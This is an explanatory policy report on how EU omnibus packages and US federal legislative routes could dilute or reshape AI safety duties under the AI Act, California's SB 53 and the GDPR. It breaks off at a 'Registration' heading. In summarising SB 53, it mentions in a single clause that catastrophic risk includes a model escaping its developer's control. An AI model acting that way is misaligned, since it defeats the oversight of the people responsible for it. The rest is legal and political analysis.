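# Do deregulatory omnibus packages weaken or reshape AI safety obligations?

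## Omnibus packages, the AI duties at stake, and how to judge a change

An omnibus package is a single legislative act, or a set of acts advanced together, that changes many rules a legislature could have changed separately. Legislatures have long written budgets this way. Since 2025 the European Union has also used omnibus packages to cut back regulation, which it officially calls simplification, and in July 2026 one such package amended the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, members of Congress tried in 2025 and 2026 to use large federal bills to override state AI laws. Supporters describe such measures as relief for companies that face too many overlapping rules, while opponents see them as deregulation that could not pass if it were labeled as such. Which side is right about AI safety depends on what happens to particular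 duties, which is seldom clear from a package's title.

### How an omnibus moves through the EU

The European Commission, in *Simplification*, defines an omnibus proposal as a package of legislative proposals that amends several existing EU acts, usually within one policy area. The Commission is the EU's executive and proposes nearly all EU laws. Between January 2025 and June 2026 it put forward twelve omnibus packages, on subjects from farm subsidies to tyre labels. It aims to cut administrative costs by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. National leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*.

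The proposals in a package can be adopted separately. The digital package of 19 November 2025 contained two, one on AI and one on data and privacy rules. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI proposal on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The other is still under negotiation. The AI omnibus is therefore narrower than its name suggests. The adopted act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends only the AI Act and the EU's regulations on civil aviation and on machinery.

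Delays tend to become law before the other changes in a package. In May 2025 the Commission proposed a package of five acts, one of which postponed by two years companies' duty to check their battery supply chains. That postponement became law in under two months, while the other four proposals have reached at most provisional agreement. The chemicals package split in the same way. A measure that moves a duty's start date without changing its content is called a stop-the-clock measure.

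Each proposal goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on an identical text (Council of the EU, *The ordinary legislative procedure*). In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones. The governments may then agree on a "general approach", which in practice serves as their negotiating mandate. Parliament's mandate usually comes from the committee responsible, whose members vote on a report and on whether to open talks. One-tenth of all members of Parliament can force a full vote on the committee's decision to open talks. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 187 committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term; opponents challenged 20 of them and overturned none.

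The negotiators then meet in trilogues, closed three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. They work from a table with four columns, three for the institutions' positions and one for the emerging compromise. The talks produce a provisional agreement on the whole text, which Parliament's committee approves in a single vote and sends to the full house. Members may still table amendments then, but any amendment that passed would reopen the deal with the Council, so most members face a choice between the whole text and nothing. Most EU law is passed this way, but bundling puts more into the single vote.

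AK Europa, which speaks for Austrian labour interests, raises a separate complaint in *Omnibus packages*, that the packages often take a fast track without the usual public consultation. The AI omnibus did take less than eight months from proposal to adoption, though its preamble cites consultations with stakeholders.

### The American routes

Congress has no standing simplification programme. Its members look for a bill to which they can attach measures that would not pass alone, mainly because a minority in the Senate can hold up most bills indefinitely (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

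Budget reconciliation avoids that hurdle. It is an expedited process for changing taxes and spending, and because debate is limited, a simple majority is enough to pass a bill. Gould (2024), in *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, describes how majorities have used it to try to make major policy on immigration, labour and climate. The Byrd rule restricts this by letting any senator object to matter in the bill that is "extraneous" to the budget. Senator Robert Byrd proposed the rule in 1985, complaining of 122 such items in a single bill. If an objection succeeds, the text is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

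*The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists six tests for extraneous matter in a reconciliation bill. The most contested test excludes provisions whose budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to their policy effects, even when those budgetary effects are large. In 2015 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that a reconciliation bill could not repeal the requirement that most Americans carry health insurance. Repealing that requirement and a parallel one for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian did let senators cut the penalty for going uninsured to zero. A federal order that states stop enforcing their AI laws does not by itself change federal spending or revenue. To include it in a reconciliation bill, its supporters would have to rewrite it as a condition on federal funds and persuade the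 parliamentarian that the funds are more than a pretext.

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, attracts riders for a different reason, which is that it reliably passes. The fiscal 2025 bill was the 64th in consecutive years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives that record as part of the reason other committees' legislation so often rides on it. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) reported that the amendments the House adopted that year included provisions on crack cocaine, rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon. Legislators feel bound to pass the bill, and they will accept many provisions they dislike to do so. The Byrd rule does not apply, but the bill still faces the Senate's ordinary 60-vote hurdle, and the negotiators who write the final text can drop any rider that endangers it.

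That leaves the large stand-alone bill, in which sponsors gather everything they want on a subject. It has no procedural privilege and no deadline, so the sponsors have to win the votes of 60 senators with its contents. This gives them a strong reason to include something popular.

### The AI duties at stake

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger they pose and bans the worst. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The AI omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Companies may sell these in the EU only if they meet certain requirements (European Parliament, 2024).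 Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text have to mark the output as artificial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for doing so for systems that were on the market before August. Most AI poses minimal risk and faces no further obligation.

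General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and on which other companies build their products, sit outside this ladder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the case for treating them separately, which is that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application makes them visible. The AI Act sets limited duties, such as transparency, for all these models and stricter ones for models "with systemic risk", the nearest EU category to a frontier model. The AI Office within the Commission supervises the models, and the Council of the EU lists it in *Artificial intelligence* among the bodies that enforce the act.

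Few other governments place a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China, and found such a duty only in the EU. If the EU weakened it, the other nineteen would have no equivalent to replace it.

The main American counterpart is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, identifies it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

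Such a developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

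This is a light law. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be; developers write their own frameworks and must follow them. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Still, the law makes developers produce documents that might not otherwise exist. Schwab and colleagues note that its two central concepts, catastrophic risk and the critical safety incident, have no direct counterparts in the EU regime, so European filings would not simply replace Californian ones.

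Congress has passed no equivalent of California's SB 53. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, he pointed to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework." Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* attributes that absence to a federal debate that had stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress could therefore use a federal package to end California's duties without amending SB 53 or creating federal duties in their place. New York's frontier AI statute, the RAISE Act, could be preempted in the same way.

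SB 53 also lets federal law take over incident reporting without ending the duty to report. California may accept compliance with a federal standard that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own, and a developer would then report to the federal government instead of the state.

### Telling dilution from reshaping

A change dilutes a duty if it requires less, binds fewer parties, delays when the duty applies or weakens enforcement. It reshapes a duty if it alters the duty's form, its supervisor or the law that contains it without clearly lowering the protection it gives. In the preamble of the AI omnibus, legislators describe the changes as easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. That description is little help in telling dilution from reshaping, because legislators write preambles to justify laws. The Bertelsmann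 Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, examined the first six EU packages and concluded that parts of the agenda "weaken standards", but those packages came before the one on AI.

It is better to compare the duty before and after, on five points:

- **Scope:** which companies, models or uses the duty covers.
- **Content:** what they have to do.
- **Start date:** when they have to begin.
- **Supervisor:** which authority oversees them.
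- **Enforcement:** what powers that authority has, what a breach costs, and who can bring a case.

The baseline is the law as it stood before the package, not the package's first draft, because an alarming draft makes almost any final text look moderate. Small edits can matter. The AI Act obliged companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but after the omnibus they only have to take measures to support its development. The duty has the same scope but requires less. In the American health-insurance case, by contrast, Congress could leave the content of a duty alone and reduce the penalty for breaching it to zero.

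To illustrate the scoring, suppose a law requires every developer of a frontier model to have an outside laboratory test each new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The duty starts on 1 January 2027 and covers six new models a year. National agencies supervise it, and a breach carries a fine of up to 2% of yearly turnover. A legislature then considers three amendments.

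| Point | Start moves to 1 January 2029 | Only models "intended for biological research" need the test | One central office replaces the national agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same | Diluted: one model a year, down from six | Same |
| Content | Same | Same | Same |
| Start date | Diluted: twelve models skip the test | Same | Same |
| Supervisor | Same | Same | Reshaped |
| Enforcement | Same | Same | Depends on the office's powers and staff |

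The twelve models stay in use after the delay ends in 2029, and opponents of the duty gain two years to seek its repeal, so the delay is less mild than it looks beside the other two changes. The EU defended the delay in its AI omnibus on the reasonable ground that the technical standards companies needed were late. Similarly, if no laboratory had a workable test by 2027, the duty would have produced paperwork and little safety. Delaying it would still count as dilution on the start date, but less safety would be lost than the two years suggest. Anyone could check this defence by finding out when a workable test became available.

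The narrower definition does more damage because it has no end date and lets developers decide what their models are intended for. A general-purpose model that happens to be very good at biology would fall outside the definition.

The central office could be stronger than what it replaced, with one expert team doing what many thinly staffed agencies could not. But if it opened with only a handful of inspectors and no right to examine a model, the enforcement row would also be marked "diluted". Judging a change of supervisor therefore requires checking the new supervisor's budget and legal powers.

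Adding up the cells would be a mistake because one can outweigh the other four. In the extreme case, preemption without a federal substitute reduces scope to zero, leaving nothing to assess on the other four points.

### Why legislators bundle, and what an attached ban can buy

Some bundling has a legitimate reason. Laws refer to one another, so changing one without updating related laws creates contradictions. The Commission defends omnibus proposals on grounds of "efficiency and coherence", which is a fair argument for AI inside machinery, where two regulations overlap.

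Other bundles exist to assemble a majority. Members support a measure they do not care for in return for support on one they do, which political scientists call vote trading, or logrolling. For example, if two proposals each have 30 keen supporters in a chamber of 100, with no overlap, both fail alone but can have 60 votes as a package. A single bill also protects the bargain, because with separate votes the first group could pass its measure and then refuse to support the second group's. Members who have to explain an unpopular clause at home can also point to the rest of the package.

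An attached ban is a prohibition of a widely condemned harm inside a package with a different main purpose. It is an odd thing to trade because hardly anyone opposes its aim, so its supporters ought to be able to pass it alone, without voting for deregulation in return. It gains bargaining value if no other bill is likely to carry it soon, or if members fear that voters will see a vote against the package as a vote against the ban.

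Suppose that 46 members of a 100-member chamber back a deregulatory bill, five short of a majority. Its sponsors add a ban on AI-generated sexual images, which wins over 10 opponents. If all the original supporters stay, the package passes with 56 votes. But the ban could also drive away supporters, perhaps members who worry about free expression or about compliance costs for AI companies. (According to the AI omnibus's preamble, its own ban interferes with both freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.) If 8 of the original 46 leave, the package fails with 46 + 10 − 8 = 48 votes. For the package to pass, the ban has to win at least five more votes than it loses.

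The bill's initial support matters as much as the number of members who switch, so an attached ban can move many votes without changing the result. If 53 members had backed the bill from the outset, the same 10 switches would have raised its support to 63, but it would have passed without them. In a chamber that requires 60 votes, a bill that starts with 46 and gains 10 still falls four short.

The best evidence that a ban changed an outcome would be a package that failed without it and then passed with it, with little else altered. Such clear comparisons are rare. The next best evidence would be a reliable count from before the ban was added, showing the package short of a majority, and enough members who then switched and gave the ban as their reason. Reasons that members give before the vote are stronger evidence than those they give later, when they would all prefer to have voted for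 the popular clause. If the majority was already secure before the ban was added, the ban did not produce it. Evidence that another bill was about to deliver the same ban can also rule out the claim.

A ban might also win one side better terms without deciding whether the package passes. In a trilogue, Parliament might accept a longer delay to some safety duty in exchange for a prohibition it wanted. Successive versions of the four-column table might show such a trade, but the talks are closed, and Del Monte quotes an EU court ruling that the minutes are too patchy to make up for this. American evidence is easier to find. Recorded votes in Congress show how each member voted, and the explanatory statement accompanying the final defence bill lists the provisions negotiators left out. In either system, a lopsided final vote would count against the claim, though not conclusively, since some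 members join a majority only once they can see it will win.

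## The EU omnibuses on sustainability reporting and data protection

The EU's first omnibus package shows how opponents of a duty can use the time a delay gives them. Legislators postponed companies' duties under two sustainability laws in April 2025 and cut them in February 2026. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires companies to publish externally audited information about their effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and to act on what they find. Both are directives, so national governments must write them into national law.

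### A delay with the cuts already on the table

The Commission proposed the package on 26 February 2025 and put the postponement in a separate act so that legislators could pass it before debating the content. They passed it on 14 April, 47 days later, which the National Law Review (2025) called record time. To move faster, they waived the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft.

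The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025) gave large companies that had not yet begun sustainability reporting two more years to publish their first reports, which had been due in 2026 for the 2025 financial year. Listed small and medium-sized companies also got two more years. The directive did not delay reporting for companies that had already begun, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. It also gave governments an extra year to write their national due diligence laws and moved the first start date for due diligence, which applies to the largest companies, from July 2027 to July 2028.

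Legislators explained their purpose openly in the preamble. They cited the Commission's plans to simplify the reporting duties and said they wanted to spare companies "unnecessary and avoidable costs" in the meantime. Companies could avoid those costs only if the duties were soon to be reduced.

The Commission wanted both delay and cuts from the start, so this case is weak evidence that delay causes cuts. The Commission argued to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it had to postpone and simplify the duties at the same time, because otherwise the amendments would have taken longer and left companies in more uncertainty (European Ombudsman, *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules*, 2025).

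The delay made the cuts easier. Under the 2022 law, for example, a manufacturer with 300 employees, €60 million in turnover and no stock-market listing owed its first report in 2026. The postponement moved that to 2028, and the second act then removed the company from the law before it had to report. Without the postponement, the company would have spent 2025 collecting data and paid much of the cost of reporting before it was exempted. Legislators could also have examined reports from thousands of such companies before deciding whether to keep the duty.

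But the cuts also reached companies that the delay did not cover. A listed company with 700 employees, for example, had already reported on 2024. The second act releases it from the 2027 financial year onwards and allows its government to exempt it for 2025 and 2026.

### What the second act removed

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal exactly one year after the Commission proposed it. The table compares the directive with the law before the package. The old reporting thresholds come from *Omnibus I package*, a summary by the law firm Eubelius.

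| Point | Sustainability reporting | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Before: listed companies, and others that met two of three tests (€25 million balance sheet, €50 million turnover, 250 employees). After: over €450 million turnover and over 1,000 employees | Before: over €450 million turnover and 1,000 employees. After: over €1.5 billion turnover and 5,000 employees |
| Content | Fewer data points; no standards for particular sectors | No climate transition plan; a narrower search for harm |
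| Start date | Two years later for companies not yet reporting | July 2029 for the largest companies, instead of July 2027 |
| Supervisor | Same | Same |
| Enforcement | The Commission no longer has to write standards for a stricter level of audit | No EU-wide civil liability; fines of at most 3% of worldwide turnover |

The preamble gives thresholds but doesn't count the companies released. The law firm A&O Shearman estimates in *Agreement on the CSRD/CS3D Omnibus Package* that the deal removed around 90% of companies from the reporting law and around 70% from the due-diligence law. PRI, an investor network, also estimates a reporting cut of around 90% and says this leaves about 5,000 companies, which implies that the law covered roughly 50,000 before. Eunews (2025) reported a cut of more than 85%. None of these figures is official, but the reporting estimates are close enough that the exact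 number hardly matters.

The companies still covered also have less to do. Under the due-diligence law, they first identify the general areas where harm is most likely, using only information "reasonably available" to them, which generally means they don't question their suppliers. They investigate in depth only where harm is likely and severe. A company that follows this procedure has complied even if it misses an abuse. There is a reasonable case for some of this, because large companies had been sending long questionnaires to small suppliers that had no staff to answer them. The same act gives suppliers with up to 1,000 employees the right to refuse excessive requests for information to be used in sustainability reports.

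The changes to climate duties are harder to defend as simplification. The 2024 law required companies to adopt and carry out a plan compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, as Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains. Legislators called the duty disproportionate and repealed it. According to PRI, companies now have to disclose a plan under the reporting law only if they have one.

Victims of abuses lose the common EU rules on suing a company for damages and have to rely on national law. Governments must still ensure that a company found liable pays full compensation.

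The act also limits the rules national governments can set. The 2024 law already barred them from departing from some of its provisions. Parliament and the Council extended the bar to most of the core due diligence process, including the duties to identify harm, address it and handle complaints. A government can still write stricter rules for particular products or risks, but not for due diligence in general. This resembles American preemption, except that the EU left a common standard in place of the national ones.

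Legislators postponed the start of the due-diligence duty twice. They justified the first postponement partly by companies' need to see Commission guidelines. They gave the same reason for the second, which leaves two years between the guidelines, due in July 2027, and the start of the duty. Clifford Chance notes that the Commission will not have to review how the law works until July 2031.

The politics of the package help explain some of these cuts. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) reached a compromise with the social democrats and the liberals. The compromise kept climate plans compulsory in a weaker form and accepted the Council's thresholds for both laws, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus, EPP, S&D and Renew Europe groups at European Parliament reach agreement*. Lara Wolters, who was following the file for the social democrats, resigned from that role.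 The full Parliament then rejected the responsible committee's mandate in October 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Institutions Agree Substance-Related Amendments to CSRD and CSDDD Under ESG Omnibus* (2026).

The EPP found its majority further right instead. Frank Bold's *Final Omnibus 1 Agreement*, a statement from a group critical of the deal, describes this as an alliance with the far right to water down the laws. Eunews attributes the cut in scope to the same parties, which seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because the centrists had already accepted the thresholds in the final law. The change of majority probably led to the removal of the climate-plan duty.

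ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Strike Deal to Cut Sustainability Reporting, Due Diligence Laws* reports that the United States and Qatar had threatened trade and energy consequences if the laws covered their companies. The final act still covers foreign companies, but only those with large sales in the EU.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Before the Commission makes a proposal with significant effects, its own "Better Regulation" rules normally require a public consultation and an impact assessment, which compares the economic, social and environmental consequences of several options. The Commission omitted both for the sustainability omnibus, saying that competitiveness was a matter "of critical urgency".

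Civil society groups complained about the due-diligence part in April 2025. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined their complaint together with others about proposals on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The groups argued that the Commission's substitute for an impact assessment mostly described what business associations had asked for, and that the Commission had invited very few civil society representatives to its meetings in February 2025. The Commission also relied on the impact assessment for the original law, which had supported a broad scope. The groups reasonably objected that if circumstances had changed so much that the law needed rewriting before it applied, the old assessment could hardly justify the new version.

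The Commission replied that its rules were not legally binding, that they allowed exceptions in urgent cases and that it had gathered the relevant evidence. The Ombudsman found in November 2025 that the shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. She objected mainly that the rules did not define urgency, so the Commission's leadership could in principle declare anything urgent. She also found that the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft, although its fast-track procedure allows 48 hours.

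In February 2026 the Commission agreed to record and explain future exceptions, and to consider "more transparent parameters" for urgency. The list of parameters it published two months later sensibly includes legal deadlines and the consequences of not acting, but it also includes "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could cover almost any proposal a Commission president considers a priority. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June without accepting that these steps would be enough. The Ombudsman said she would look again once the Commission had revised its rules.

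One of her doubts is whether the Commission's evidence for an urgent proposal would arrive before the vote. The Commission promises to publish it within three months, but Parliament and the Council took only 47 days to adopt the sustainability postponement.

The decision was a modest win for the complainants, although ClientEarth, an environmental law group, called it a "significant victory". An Ombudsman cannot annul a law, and the sustainability cuts had been adopted four months earlier. The finding about procedure means that the Commission did not do the work that would have helped people judge the cuts, but it does not show that they were bad policy.

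The same gap affects the savings estimates for the wider simplification programme. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives the Commission's figures for its November 2025 digital package: savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 from the omnibus changes, and another €150 billion a year from European Business Wallets, a digital tool companies would use to deal with one another and with public authorities. These figures cover companies' savings, whereas an impact assessment would also have estimated what people lose when a duty is removed. If the Commission's figures are even roughly right, by far the largest saving in the package comes from better administration, which doesn't require weakening any duty.

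### The data omnibus

*Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed the digital package, too, without a full impact assessment. The half that deals with data would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two of the amendments matter most for AI developers.

One proposed change would narrow what counts as personal data. The GDPR applies only to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person, so a narrower definition would reduce the information that every duty in the law covers. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI company. The records would remain personal data for the hospital but might not be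 for the company, which could in that case train a model on them without any of the GDPR's duties.

Rijo describes this as writing into law a September 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that such coded data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, disagree and issued a joint opinion against the change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". If he is right, the GDPR would cover less data, but if the amendment only restates the ruling, companies gain some certainty and few new freedoms.

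The other amendment concerns the legal basis for training AI. Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and the best known is consent. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interest", unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The Commission would confirm in the GDPR that companies can develop and operate AI on this basis. A separate exception would allow leftover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, in training sets.

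The effect of this change depends on how a court would rule without it. A developer that already relies on legitimate interest would mainly gain protection from lawsuits. People would keep a right to object, but that right is less useful once a model has been trained, because removing one person's posts from it is difficult.

Other changes more plainly weaken data protection. Companies would have to notify regulators only of data breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. They could also refuse data access requests they judged abusive. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and Turki reports that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the proposal is likely to weaken workers' data rights.

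The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data and instead proposed rules on coded data, with technical advice from the European Data Protection Board. They accepted legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, with the right to object. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

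According to Rudl, civil society groups had welcomed only one of the Commission's proposals, which would have made websites respect a single privacy choice set in the browser and spared people most cookie banners. Germany and France warned that it would harm the European economy, and the Council rejected it. A popular clause therefore may not win support for an unpopular package, because negotiators can remove the clause and keep the rest.

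The position satisfied neither side. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called it a retreat from simplification and a step in entirely the wrong direction. Businesses have similar complaints about the programme as a whole. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and a representative of the lobby group BusinessEurope said that burden reduction was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks (cited in Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

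Digital-rights groups think the Council went much too far. Shortly before the Council's agreement, the privacy group noyb wrote in its *Ranking* that governments had largely accepted "massive loopholes" for AI companies. It graded more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament and found that the EPP had done most to weaken privacy, while the social democrats, the Greens and the Left had positive scores overall. Because noyb campaigns against the package and set the grades itself, the scores are more reliable for showing whether each group strengthened or weakened privacy than for showing how far apart the groups are. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* takes a position between the two camps. Berjon, an independent technologist, supports simplification but finds that only a few of the provisions achieve it and that more of them would work against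 the Commission's own aims.

As of December 2026, the GDPR is unchanged. Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and the three-way talks can begin only after that. The definition of personal data seems fairly unlikely to be narrowed, since the Council would have to abandon its own position. The Commission and the Council both support the easier legal basis for AI training, and only Parliament could still stop it.

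### Lessons for the AI Act

The AI omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The sustainability delay is a weaker precedent than it looks for cutting those rules before they apply, because it came with a proposal to cut the same duties, whereas the EU justified the AI delay by the lateness of technical standards. A new proposal on the content of the high-risk rules during 2027 would be a warning sign. Such a proposal would not be surprising, because the commissioner responsible for digital policy intends to continue the "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital laws, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification*, published in November 2026.

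The sustainability precedent fits the high-risk AI rules better than the duties on frontier models. Tens of thousands of companies in every sector stood to gain from the sustainability cuts, many of them mid-sized European firms whose governments were willing to argue for them. The high-risk rules also cover ordinary employers, banks and manufacturers, but the frontier-model duties apply to only a handful of developers, most of them American. A higher company-size threshold like the one used in 2026 would exempt none of the largest developers, and few European companies would save a noticeable amount. Pressure on these duties is more likely to come from the US government, as it did when the sustainability laws were set to cover American companies.

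The two omnibuses also differ in who defended the existing law. Support from campaigners and some businesses was not enough to protect the sustainability duties. PRI says that it and more than 475 investors and companies had argued for simplification that kept the key elements. The GDPR has been in force since 2018, and it has independent authorities whose job includes advising on changes to it. These authorities publicly opposed the new definition, and the Council dropped it. They had less success on AI training, where governments expected economic benefits. The AI Act's high-risk rules have no comparable enforcement record, and the AI Office, as part of the Commission, is poorly placed to oppose the Commission's own proposals.

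## High-risk AI rules in the EU's 2026 AI omnibus

The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start. The act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or lending. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product regulated by EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. This applies only if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale.

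The core duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider has to manage risks, train the system on suitable data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure adequate accuracy and security. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. Under the 2024 act, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products.

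### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, gave two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules. European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards, the technical documents companies can follow to show that they comply. Many governments had also not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of the testing industry's association TIC Council, who said that no testing company could get approval to assess AI systems without national authorities. A provider that needed an outside assessment might then have had no lawful way to sell its product.

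Both problems were real, though the Commission contributed to the wider delay. The AI Act gave it until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May.

The lateness of standards also doesn't determine how long the delay should be. KAN (2026), a German occupational safety body, pointed out in March that many standards were expected by the end of 2026, and saw no convincing case for the proposed postponements. If they arrive by then, providers of systems for listed uses will have about eleven months to apply them before the new start date, which seems reasonable. Product manufacturers will have nineteen months, which is harder to justify.

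Pressure to change the treatment of machinery and the definition of a safety component arose during the negotiations; the Commission had proposed neither change. According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, the EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and the liberals wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI. Talks stalled on 29 April 2026. In its 6 May letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), industriAll Europe, the federation of manufacturing, mining and energy unions, asked Parliament's lead negotiator to preserve the protections for workers.

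The negotiators reached a deal the next day, after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July. EU laws normally take effect twenty days after publication. That would have been 13 August, after the high-risk duties had begun, so legislators shortened the wait to three days.

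In the sustainability package, the Commission put the postponement in a separate act. The AI omnibus combined the delay and the substantive changes in a single regulation, so anyone who thought companies needed more time had to accept the other changes too. The approaching August deadline left little time to separate them.

### The changes, duty by duty

The table compares the original act, the Commission's proposal and the final text. Small mid-caps are firms that are too large for the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company but have fewer than 750 employees.

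| Duty | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
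| Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk | Required, with a summary of the reasons | No registration; providers keep their assessment on file | Required, without the reasons or the countries of sale |
| AI literacy | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level among staff | The Commission and governments encourage companies to do so | Companies take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
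| Watermarking by generative systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Relief for small mid-caps | None | Simpler documentation, proportionate quality management, lower fines | Largely as proposed |
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | Providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of any system or model, where necessary | The same wider group, where strictly necessary |

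Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission on registration, literacy, watermarking and sensitive data, but they kept the Commission's latest start dates and removed the chance of an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for listed uses would have started on 1 July 2027 under its proposal, five months before the date now fixed. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, since the proposal could have left them with only six months' notice. But these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are delayed again, companies will have the same argument for postponement that they had in 2025.

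The delay also has a lasting effect, because the act generally exempts a high-risk system first sold before the start date until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the exemption covers every unit of the same "type and model". For example, a company that launches software in November 2027 to rank job applicants can still sell that version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to meet them from the start. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions will probably lapse within a few years, but providers have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

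#### Registration

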